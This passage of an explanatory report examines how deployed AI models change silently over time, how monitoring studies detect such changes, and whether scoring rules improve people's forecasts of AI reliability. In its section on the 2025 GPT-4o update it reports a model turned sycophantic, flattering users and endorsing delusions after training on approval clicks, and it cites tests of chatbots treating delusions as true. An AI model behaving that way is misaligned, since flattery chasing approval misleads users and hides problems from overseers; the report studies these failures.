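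In the loan experiments, where people had some knowledge of the subject, the content of the explanations also affected trust. Trust rose when the AI switched from highlighting details such as the month of the loan to highlighting income and credit scores, and fell when it switched the other way. In each experiment, all the groups saw the same predictions, so the changes in trust had nothing to do with how often the model was right.

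### Whether to announce an update

These experiments give some reason to worry that people will read update notices as good news, but the statistical case for notices is stronger. In the earlier example, updates gave the support team a 5% risk each month of going over its error limit. If the provider announces every update, the team can instead use a risk of 30% for months with an update and zero for the others. It also knows when to start a new count.

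But the team can't tell from a bare notice whether the new version is better or worse, or on which questions. Even an accurate announcement that the model now gets 95% of warranty questions right instead of 90% would give the team no reason to start reading the answers about gifts, and the team might read fewer answers than before. A notice that named the kinds of question the new version does worse on would be much more useful. Solomon and colleagues' results suggest that people can use such information when they see clear examples.

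Users may suspect a change even if the provider doesn't announce one. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) mentions Reddit discussions about apparent changes in the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and a backlash against updates that altered how the chatbot Replika conversed. Such complaints show that people sometimes notice a difference, but not how many changes go unnoticed. The paper also argues that people may change how they use a system merely because they believe it has been updated, even if it hasn't.

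A direct test of update notices would announce some updates and not others, and the updates would make the model better, worse or no different. It would ask people to estimate the model's accuracy on each kind of task before and after each update. Neither Pareek and colleagues nor Wang and Yin did this. They also didn't ask people how long the new version would stay that accurate. To estimate that, a user would need to know how often her provider changes the model, which she can learn from notices only if the provider announces every change.

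## How often deployed AI systems change

Providers do not announce every change, so researchers have tried to count changes by sending a deployed model the same input at different times and comparing the replies. This gives a rough estimate of how often models change, but there is much less evidence on how often a change makes a model worse.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

An early comparison shows how much one update can alter. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but the pattern of the changes is still useful. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

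| Task | What counted as success | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | Correct answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| US medical licensing questions | Correct answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that require searching Wikipedia | Exact match with the reference answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion-poll questions | Giving an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems | Code passes the tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
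| The same problems | Code passes after removal of surrounding text | 52.0% | 70.0% |

GPT-3.5 moved the other way on prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

A system's behaviour can change without a loss of ability, as in the two programming rows. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the automatic judge could not run most of it. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved more problems than the March version had.

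The result for prime numbers has a similar explanation. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in March GPT-4 wrote about 640 characters per number. In June it skipped the reasoning, wrote about four characters, and almost always answered that the number was not prime. Half the test numbers were prime, so this habit scores about 50%. Only about 11% of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so the same habit would score about 89% on numbers drawn at random from that range. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the gap between the versions was much smaller, 59.6% against 51.0%.

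Chen and colleagues attribute much of the change to GPT-4 following instructions less well, which they tested separately from its skill at any task. GPT-4 followed 99.5% of instructions to give a yes-or-no answer in square brackets in March, but only 0.5% in June, when it used the brackets but capitalised the answer. GPT-4 followed an instruction to avoid "sorry" and "as an AI model" 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. But its success rate on three other formatting instructions changed by 4 percentage points or less, although it got worse at following some of them in pairs.

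The distinction between behaviour and ability matters more to some users than to others. A programmer who reads the code can delete the formatting marks in a second. But if a company's software runs the code automatically, nine in ten answers would fail, making the system much less reliable for that company even if the model has become a better programmer. The company can probably fix the problem in a day by stripping out the marks, but it could not restore a lost ability that way.

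A model's answers can also change much more than its overall score does. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so between 4 and 8 answers in every 100 must have gone from right to wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one point on the same exam, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

Some of the difference between two tests is due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the opinion questions, its answers differed on 2.8% of them between two runs of the March version, 7.0% between two runs of the June version, and 27% between the two versions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls comparing a model with itself a null test. He reviewed repeated tests of deployed models, and none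 included a statement of the smallest change it could reliably detect.

OpenAI offered the March and June versions separately, so the comparison measures the size of one update. Researchers have to monitor many models continuously to find out how often they change.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked log probabilities for 189 endpoints from 10 providers in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. An endpoint is an address where one provider serves one model, so a model that three companies offer has at least three endpoints.

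Chauvin and colleagues' method uses the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. A model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded these logarithms for the first token of the reply.

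The figures vary a little even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process different customers' requests together. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compared the averages of 24 hourly readings with the averages of the next 24. They reported a change only if the averages differed by at least 1.0, meaning the probabilities had typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. The difference also had to be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level.

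Monitoring over more than four months detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Some endpoints were tracked for only part of that period, and the total monitoring time was 42.8 endpoint-years. That gives 37/42.8, or 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

If the risk of a change is constant over time, this is about 7% a month, and the chance of six months without a detected change is 0.93⁶, or about 65%. With only 37 changes, sampling error alone gives a range of about 55% to 74%. The true range is wider because the changes were not all independent. For example, two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. The average endpoint was observed for less than three months, so the six-month figure assumes that the risk stays constant for longer than most of the data can show.

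The average also conceals large differences between providers:

| Provider | Endpoint-years | Detected changes | Changes per year | Chance of six months without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 33% |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 39% |
| Azure | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 54% |
| Crusoe | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 63% |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 65% |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 66% |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 84% |
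| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | at least 80% |
| Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | at least 45% |

(The last two rows use the rule of three, at 95% confidence.)

If OpenAI's endpoints changed at the overall rate, they should have had about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. The 65% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for OpenAI's customers, and it is much too optimistic for customers of Fireworks. The figures for Azure, Crusoe and xAI are based on one or two changes each and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

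Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that hosts such a model can still change the software, hardware or numerical precision used to run it, although Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might expect open-weight models to be especially stable. Open-weight models probably also made up most of the sample, which would help explain their large share of the changes.

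No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The sample is not representative either, because the method works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), detects changes from the written output alone and applies this method to 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

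### Why a change is not a failure

The 65% figure is the chance that the monitor detects no change for six months. The monitor never checks whether answers are correct, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that the system's error rate stays within a limit. Chauvin and colleagues think one of the 37 changes probably affected only how the endpoint displayed tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same.

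As in the earlier example of the support team, the time to degradation also depends on what share of changes push the error rate over the limit. At 0.86 changes a year, the chances are:

| Share of changes that break the limit | Chance of six months without such a change |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 30% | 88% |
| 100% | 65% |

Chauvin and colleagues did not measure this share, and a single customer could hardly do so. If the true share is 30%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 changes. At the average rate, a team watching one endpoint would need about 94 years to see that many, and it would have to check several hundred answers after each change. Many customers or researchers would have to pool their results, and the share would still differ between tasks and between limits.

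The monitor also misses some changes that matter. Because it sends one letter and reads one token back, it cannot detect that a provider has started cutting long answers short at busy times. A day of hourly readings will usually miss a fault that affects one request in a hundred. It also cannot detect a change in what customers ask.

Even a direct test of behaviour can miss a change if the settings are wrong. Kaplan took a small model that reasons before it answers and trained versions of it on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched on, a version trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused these changes deliberately, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such changes are. But a customer who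 turns reasoning off to save money could encounter a change that tests with reasoning on had missed.

A cheap monitor is still useful for deciding when to test a system more thoroughly. Hourly monitoring with Chauvin and colleagues' method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives they tested. The support team could check a few answers each week and run a larger check whenever the monitor detects a change, as it would after an announced update.

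### Model names and what lies behind them

How often a model changes depends partly on the name the customer uses to request it. Some names refer to a fixed version, often by its date. Others, called aliases, refer to whichever version the provider currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of deepseek-chat, an alias that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for ten documented releases in nineteen months, or about one every two months. Consumer chatbots can change about as often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Both rates are roughly six or seven times the average that Chauvin and colleagues found.

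An update behind an alias can reverse a finding about the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial ideas. Another AI model played the user for 20 turns in each conversation, and graders marked helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, and harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour was the reverse of the one that an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, had published in August.

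The August figures came from someone else's run, so differences in procedure may have contributed to the reversal. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same between the two runs. The comparison covers only one alias. The graders judged conduct rather than accuracy, so the comparison does not show whether the model made more or fewer factual errors.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that results from testing a model through a programming interface may not match how it behaves on the chat website. On the website, GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often as it did through the interface that OpenAI provides for studying the website's model. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers offering both a chatbot and a programming interface discloses which dated version its chatbot is running.

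The audit covered nine model developers and seven companies that host models for others. All nine developers offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which version each alias currently refers to. Eight keep a public record of changes, mostly covering new models and prices. Three or four of the nine document changes in the behaviour of existing versions (the paper's text and its score disagree), and two mark the changes that affect safety. Seven publish numerical safety measurements, but none lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one the company tested. One person scored the companies from public documents, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

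Customers can avoid many of these changes by choosing a fixed version. The provider will eventually retire that version but usually announces a date, which makes retirement much easier to plan for than an unannounced change. The date may depend on the host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September.

An AI system's behaviour may change even if its name stays the same. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to judge another AI system, which tried different styles of answer and learned to favour the ones GPT-4o preferred. Liu measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. In May 2026 the carry-over was strong in all eight runs, averaging 1.18 on a scale where anything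 above 0.5 counts as strong. In June, with the same procedure and model name, it was exactly zero in all eight.

Liu concludes that OpenAI silently updated the model, but the evidence for that is weak. Liu sent the requests through an intermediary, which may have switched models or developed a fault. When Liu used another service on 27 June, the effect was back, at 0.99. Every run had also scored exactly zero, which would happen if the program received no usable verdicts, because the preferences would then never move. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the same version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025, though their monitoring ended before Liu's tests began.

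A fault at an intermediary harms a customer as much as an update by the developer does. A customer whose requests pass through two companies has to estimate the chance that either one changes something.

### Scores that change when the model does not

Some claims about AI systems go out of date even though no model has changed. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 1,696 questions about everyday life in Taiwan that were moderately hard for a group of seven models. When they fixed the selection on 24 August 2026, those seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, the public leaderboard listed 108 models. Only 29 scored within that range, while 22 scored above it, with the best reaching 91.6%.

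Huang and colleagues say the range stayed accurate for about six weeks. It became outdated because other models joined the leaderboard, so the six weeks don't measure how quickly any one model improved or degraded. Their description of the range as the new middle of the field is doubtful, because 57 models scored below it and the median was 45.4%. The questions still separated strong models from weak ones, and they recommend that any claim about a test's difficulty include a date and a list of models.

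The same work shows how much a small change in instructions can alter a score. An early version of the instructions illustrated the answer format with a Chinese numbering character, but the test expected a letter from A to D. One large model copied the example and answered in Chinese characters throughout, which the scoring program could not read, and the model scored 58.2%. After Huang and colleagues rewrote the instruction, it scored 83.9%. Another model lost only 17 answers out of 60,389 because of the faulty instruction.

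A customer's change of wording could therefore matter more than a provider's update, and the effect of a rewording on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. Providers also change their instructions. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

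### What users noticed and what the companies measured

Two incidents in 2025 allow a comparison between people's impressions and a provider's own tests, because the companies published accounts of what went wrong.

The first was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed what they said. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

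Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The pre-release tests missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. The trial with users did measure how often people clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but the update had added those same clicks to the signals OpenAI used to train the model. Training on them can raise the approval rate without improving the answers, since people often approve of answers that agree with them. The trial was therefore a reasonable measure of whether users were pleased, but a poor measure of the model's reliability.

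Anthropic's case was slower and harder to see. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that sometimes made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often. The model was the same, but the systems that ran it were faulty.

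| | GPT-4o update | Claude bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the problem | 24 April 2025 | 5 August 2025 |
| What users noticed | Flattery and agreement, within days | Worse answers from early August, with more reports in late August |
| What the company's checks showed | Good results, with doubts from some expert testers | The problems went unnoticed internally for too long |
| Company's response | New instructions on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | Investigation from late August, causes identified by 12 September |

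Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes Anthropic's notice that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and that its effect grew from 29 August. A second bug lasted from 26 August to 5 September. In a 12 September entry in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported that it had found the causes, 38 days after the first bug began.

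Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the early complaints from normal variation in user feedback. This is plausible because only a small share of requests was affected. In the worst hour, on 31 August, one of the bugs affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, a repost of a report by the news site InfoQ. If a quarter of the affected answers were wrong and the usual error rate was 3%, the overall error rate in that hour would have been about 6.5%, above the support team's limit of 5%. But the team handles fewer than one refund question an hour, so it would almost certainly not have noticed the increase.

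Users as a group were better placed to notice changes than any single customer because there were so many of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. With that many users, even a rare fault produces a lot of complaints, and a striking change in manner becomes obvious within days, but a small increase in ordinary errors is less noticeable.

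In both cases some people noticed the problem before the company's measurements showed it, but this doesn't show that users or testers are good at detecting changes. Companies publish incident reports after confirming a fault, so the reports leave out complaints about models that had not changed. OpenAI does not state how often its expert testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, so the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off may have been perceptive or may just have tended to raise doubts.

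## Whether scoring rules improve people's estimates

A company can ask its testers for the probability that an update will cause trouble, then score their answers to find out how often their doubts prove right. Scoring may also improve the answers by making people more honest, getting them to try harder, or teaching them something. There is a strong mathematical case that scoring rewards honesty, but the experimental results are much less encouraging.

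### How the scores work

A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that people get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a support worker believes that her model has a probability p of staying within its error limit for the next three months, and she states the probability r. Her expected score is

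p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= r² − 2pr + p

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her answer affects only the first term, which is smallest when r, the probability she reports, equals p, the probability she believes. If she believes 80%, her expected score is 0.16 if she reports 80% and 0.20 if she reports 60% or 100%.

Some reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the unsquared difference between probability and outcome, her average penalty would be 0.32 for stating 80% but only 0.20 for stating 100%, so she would do best by exaggerating. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, review an experiment in which about 33% of answers under such a linear rule were 0% or 100%, compared with about 20% under a rule based on the Brier score. In another experiment they review, the linear rule did not produce more extreme answers.

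The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

| Stated chance of staying within the limit | Brier score if it does | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic penalty if it does | Logarithmic penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
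| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score penalizes a forecaster who was wrongly 99% sure almost as much as one who was wrongly certain. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for being wrongly certain is infinite, so the forecaster's average can never recover. Experimenters therefore cap the penalty, but a capped logarithmic rule is no longer strictly proper, as Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) point out in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*. The logarithmic score still seems the better choice where false assurances are the main danger, for example if a team stops all checking once someone says an update is 99% safe.

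### Scoring a forecast of how long a system will last

The simplest way to score a forecast of duration is to turn it into a yes-or-no question with an end date, such as whether the support model's error rate will stay at or below 5% for the next six months. The question has to cover the whole period because the error rate can rise above the limit and fall back before the end date. In the earlier example of refund questions, it was 6% in month 5 and 4% in month 6.

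Asking a forecaster about several dates shows more of what she expects than asking about one. Suppose she gives the model a 90% chance of lasting three months, 60% of lasting six and 30% of lasting twelve, and the model crosses the limit after four. Her Brier scores are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.09, which average about 0.15. They count as only one test of her judgement because the same event determined all three scores.

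The team sees only samples of the model's answers, so it also needs a test for whether the model has crossed the limit. Suppose it checks 200 answers a month and declares a crossing if more than 10 are wrong. A model with a constant error rate of 3% would fail this test in about 4% of months, and at least once in about 22% of six-month periods. If the team scores people against the test result, they score best by predicting that result, including false alarms. Someone who thinks the model has about a 90% chance of lasting six months might therefore state 70%.

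A forecaster can also give a range, such as an 80% chance that the model will degrade between months 3 and 9. Schlag and colleagues describe a proper rule for ranges that have equal chances of missing on either side. Multiplied by ten to avoid decimals, the penalty for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. These are the penalties for two ranges:

| Model degrades at | Range of 3 to 9 months | Range of 1 to 18 months |
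|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Month 12 | 6 + 10 × 3 = 36 | 17 |
| Month 24 | 6 + 10 × 15 = 156 | 17 + 10 × 6 = 77 |

If the model degrades at month 12, the wide range scores better, even though it loses 17 points for its width. The narrow range would score better if the model degraded at any time from month 2 to month 10, so one outcome can't show which forecaster had better judgement.

The factor of ten makes this an 80% range. Moving the upper end out by a month always adds 1 point to the penalty, but removes 10 points if the model lasts beyond the new end. The move lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of that is above 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves out a 10% chance on each side.

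For lifetimes, a range that leaves out 10% of the probability at each end can be much wider than necessary. If a system has a constant 10% chance of failing each month, that range runs from month 1 to about month 22. A range from now to about month 15 also has an 80% chance of containing the time of failure, and it is six months narrower. But it gives no information about early failures, which the team probably cares about most.

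### When the provider retires the model first

Suppose the provider withdraws the support model at the end of month 5, and its error rate has never crossed the limit. The team knows the model would have lasted more than five months, but not how much longer. Statisticians call such a case *censored*. The team can still score a forecast about month 3, but not one about month 6, and it can't work out the penalty for a range of 3 to 9 months.

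Dropping censored cases would reward pessimists. Suppose models have a 5% chance of degrading each month, and the provider retires any that haven't degraded after a year. About 54% of models reach retirement without degrading. If the team drops them, only models that degraded within a year remain, so a forecaster who always predicts degradation within a year gets a perfect score. Treating the retirement date as the date of degradation is no better, because it counts models that were still working well as failures.

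The logarithmic score can partly account for models that are retired before they cross the limit. If the model crosses the limit in month 4, the team scores the probability the forecaster gave to month 4. If the provider retires it after month 5, the team scores the probability she gave to it lasting longer than that. If she said 60%, her penalty is −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. The score remains proper if the retirement date is unrelated to how close the model was to degrading, as when the provider sets the date far in advance. This condition fails if the provider withdraws models because they are getting worse.

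The team could instead ask how long it will be until the error rate crosses the limit or the provider withdraws the model, whichever comes first. That question nearly always gets an answer, and it suits a team that mainly wants to know when it will next have work to do. But someone who has read the provider's retirement schedule could score well on it without knowing anything about reliability.

### Whether people report what they believe

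The proof that honesty gives the best Brier score assumes that people care only about their average result. Suppose the support worker's employer pays her $10 for a perfect forecast and reduces the payment in proportion to her Brier score. She thinks the model has an 80% chance of staying within its limit.

| She states | Payment if it does | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
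| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $8.30 |

If she lowers her answer to 70%, she loses 10 cents on average but gets $1.50 more in the bad case. A cautious person might well accept that trade. Schlag and colleagues cite two experiments in which people gave less extreme probabilities when more money was at stake.

A pull towards 50% would especially distort estimates of AI reliability, which are often close to 100%. If the support worker thinks an answer is 97% likely to be right but says 90%, she reports an error rate of 10%, more than three times the 3% she believes. If a perfect forecast pays $10, this reduces her earnings by only about 5 cents on average.

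People who already lose if an AI system fails have another reason to shade their estimates. A manager whose bonus depends on the support model can insure herself by understating its chances of staying reliable, since her forecast then pays more if the model fails and her bonus shrinks. Schlag and colleagues cite proofs that no scoring rule is proper for people with such a stake in the outcome. In one experiment with dice, participants who could also bet on an event reported lower probabilities for it. In another, a sizable number of participants hedged when the opportunity was obvious, but not when the game was more complicated. An employer would probably get more honest estimates from people whose pay doesn't depend on the system.

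In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) propose a way to keep forecasters' attitudes to risk from distorting their answers. A forecaster's score determines her chance of winning a fixed prize instead of how much she is paid. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, caution gives her no reason to shade her answer, and she should answer honestly if she wants the best chance of winning. Participants' answers were closer to the true probabilities than under the ordinary quadratic rule, which pays money according to the Brier score. But according to Charness and colleagues, participants did poorly under both rules when the true probability was 10% or 90%. A reliable AI system's chance of success is usually at least that far from 50%.

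Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to this rule as the theory predicts. Undergraduates in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance, such as 8 in 10, that a random draw would select the red one. They then stated that chance, so an honest participant only had to repeat the number. The researchers told all participants that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning an $8 prize, but showed only some of them how each possible answer changed their chance of winning.

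| | Saw the chances of winning | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| False answers, all questions | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False answers when the true chance was 50% | 24.6% | 23.7% |
| False answers when it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% | 52.8% | 20.3% |
| Participants who always answered truthfully | 15% | 50% |

Seeing the incentives nearly doubled the share of false answers, and most of the extra ones were shifted towards 50%. A participant who had been told 80% could see that answering 80% gave a 96% chance of winning if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue. Answering 70% changed these to 91% and 51%, which may look more attractive even though it lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. When a third group had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, false answers fell to 32.5%, but the drop could be due to chance. The *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation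 and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the shift towards 50%, but it reanalyses the original data, so it isn't independent evidence.

This bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men choose to compete more often than women. When participants didn't see how the scoring worked, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain the difference in competing. The data showed no such gap in confidence once participants could see the scoring.

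The experiment undermines the idea that people tell the truth because they understand the scoring rule. Participants did best when the experimenters just assured them that honesty was in their interest, and only one of the 60 people in that group asked for the details. As Charness and colleagues argue about scoring rules in general, honesty then depends on the experimenter's credibility, and the exact form of the rule may hardly matter. The experiment isn't evidence that payment makes people less honest, because it compared visible incentives with hidden ones and both groups were playing for the same prize.

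### Whether people work harder

A proper rule also gives people some reason to gather information, because a better-informed forecaster can expect a better score. Suppose the support worker could find out whether an update is due by reading the provider's announcements. She now gives the model an 80% chance of lasting three months. She would lower this to 65% if she learned that an update was due and raise it to 95% if she learned that none was. The two cases are equally likely. Her expected Brier score is 0.16 if she doesn't read the announcements and 0.1375 if she does.

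At $10 for a perfect forecast, the information is worth 22 or 23 cents to her. She may open a web page for that, but she won't spend half a day checking answers by hand. Switching to another proper rule won't solve this. Schlag and colleagues prove that, among proper rules with the same highest and lowest payments, any alternative to the quadratic rule gives a weaker incentive for accuracy over some range of beliefs. An employer who wants more checking would have to offer larger payments for accurate forecasts or pay for the checking directly.

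In an experiment by Sonnemans and Offerman, which Charness and colleagues review, participants guessed how much of a hidden wheel of fortune was blue. They could first spin it up to 20 times, much as someone might check a sample of AI answers before estimating the error rate. The number of spins measured their effort. Participants paid by the quadratic rule asked for no more spins than those paid nothing for accuracy, and the two groups' average guesses were almost identical.

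Other experiments compared only the quality of the answers. Besides the quadratic rule, several used *probability matching*. A person who states 80% agrees to swap her bet on the event for any lottery that offers a better than 80% chance of the same prize, and the experimenter then draws a lottery at random. If she understates her belief, she may have to accept a lottery worse than her bet, and if she overstates it, she may miss a better one. These are the results that Charness and colleagues report:

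| Task | How participants were paid | Compared with unpaid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting moves in a simple game | Quadratic rule | Better, but only weakly related to the actual moves (correlation 0.08) |
| Rating one's confidence in a judgement about dots | Quadratic rule | Worse on almost every measure |
| The same | Probability matching | Better |
| Predicting offers and replies in a bargaining game | Quadratic rule and others | No significant difference in accuracy |
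| Judging which of two buckets some balls came from | Probability matching | No significant difference overall |

Charness and colleagues conclude that complex paid methods don't reliably beat simply asking people for their estimates. They know of only two studies with credible statistics in which a complex paid method did better, one involving a game and the other dots. They doubt the result of the game study because its unpaid participants gave answers closer to 50%, which may have honestly reflected how little they knew.

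Danz and colleagues read the literature differently and cite some of the same experiments as evidence that properly designed payment beats no payment. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as better. In the bargaining game, paid participants' stated beliefs matched their own choices better, but their predictions of other people were no more accurate. An economist who wants to explain people's choices therefore has reason to prefer the paid answers, but the case for payment is weaker for a team that needs an accurate estimate of how often its model errs.

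The online experiments also produced conflicting results. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, randomly assigned 470 American participants to a flat fee, the binarized rule or probability matching. When participants estimated the chances of events such as the roll of a die, average accuracy didn't differ between the three groups, although less-educated participants did better with the two methods that paid for accuracy. On harder questions, about facts and about what other people knew, participants with a flat fee more often answered exactly 50%. This suggests paying for accuracy made some people think about questions they would otherwise have skipped.

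Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that both paid methods, the binarized rule and probability matching, took more time and effort than unpaid answers. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors, and probability matching reduced accuracy by less. According to a summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, participants who found probability matching difficult often tried harder and became more accurate, but those who found the binarized rule difficult did not. So some of the extra effort probably went into understanding how the payment worked instead of the question.

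All these experiments used tasks such as urns, wheels, dots and games rather than estimates of an AI system's reliability. In the dots task, though, some unpaid participants left their confidence at the default setting of 75%, so payment might also get more people to move their sliders in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, at least among those who had noticed the AI's errors.

Charness and colleagues suspect that simple payments would work better than complex ones, though few studies have tested this. For example, the support team could ask an employee how many of the next 20 answers will be right, and give her a prize if she is exactly correct. This is easy to understand but works badly for reliable systems. An employee who thinks the model is more than about 95% reliable should answer 20, so her answer would be the same whether she believes the error rate is 4% or 1%. With 100 answers,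 an employee who thinks the model is 97% reliable should say 97, but even if she is right about that rate, she has only about a 23% chance of winning.

### Whether people learn from their scores

Honesty and effort can't make up for knowledge that people have no way of getting. A support worker who has never seen the model go through an update may report her belief accurately and still be badly wrong about the next update. Seeing her scores might help her improve, but a single Brier score gives her no new information, because it is calculated from her forecast and the outcome. If she gave the model an 80% chance of staying within its limit and it crossed the limit, her score would be 0.64.

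Danz and colleagues tested a form of score feedback on another 60 participants. These participants began without seeing their chances of winning, but after each round they learned what chance their answers had given them. False answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, apparently because participants learned how the payment worked and some used this to hedge. This suggests that showing people their chances of winning can encourage false answers. The experimenters had already told participants the true probability, so the result does not show whether feedback can correct a mistaken belief.

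Scoring can also teach people what a question means. Schlag and colleagues cite research by Yaniv and Foster suggesting that people tend to give ranges with about a 50% chance of being right, even when asked for a much higher chance, apparently because they think a wider range would be uninformative. A forecaster who does this when the team asks for an 80% range will miss about half the time, and she will soon learn from the penalty of ten points a month that her ranges are too narrow. In another experiment they cite, incentives improved the calibration of people's ranges. But this forecaster will have learned how wide to make her ranges, not how long the model is likely to last.

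People would learn more from a record sorted by stated probability than from an average score. If a worker learns that only 70% of the answers she rated 90% were right, she knows to lower such ratings. Building this record requires many outcomes, which are again much harder to collect for durations than for single answers. Schlag and colleagues recommend experiments in which people see scores with only hypothetical payments attached, which would separate the effect of feedback from that of money.

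### Why scores from different periods are hard to compare

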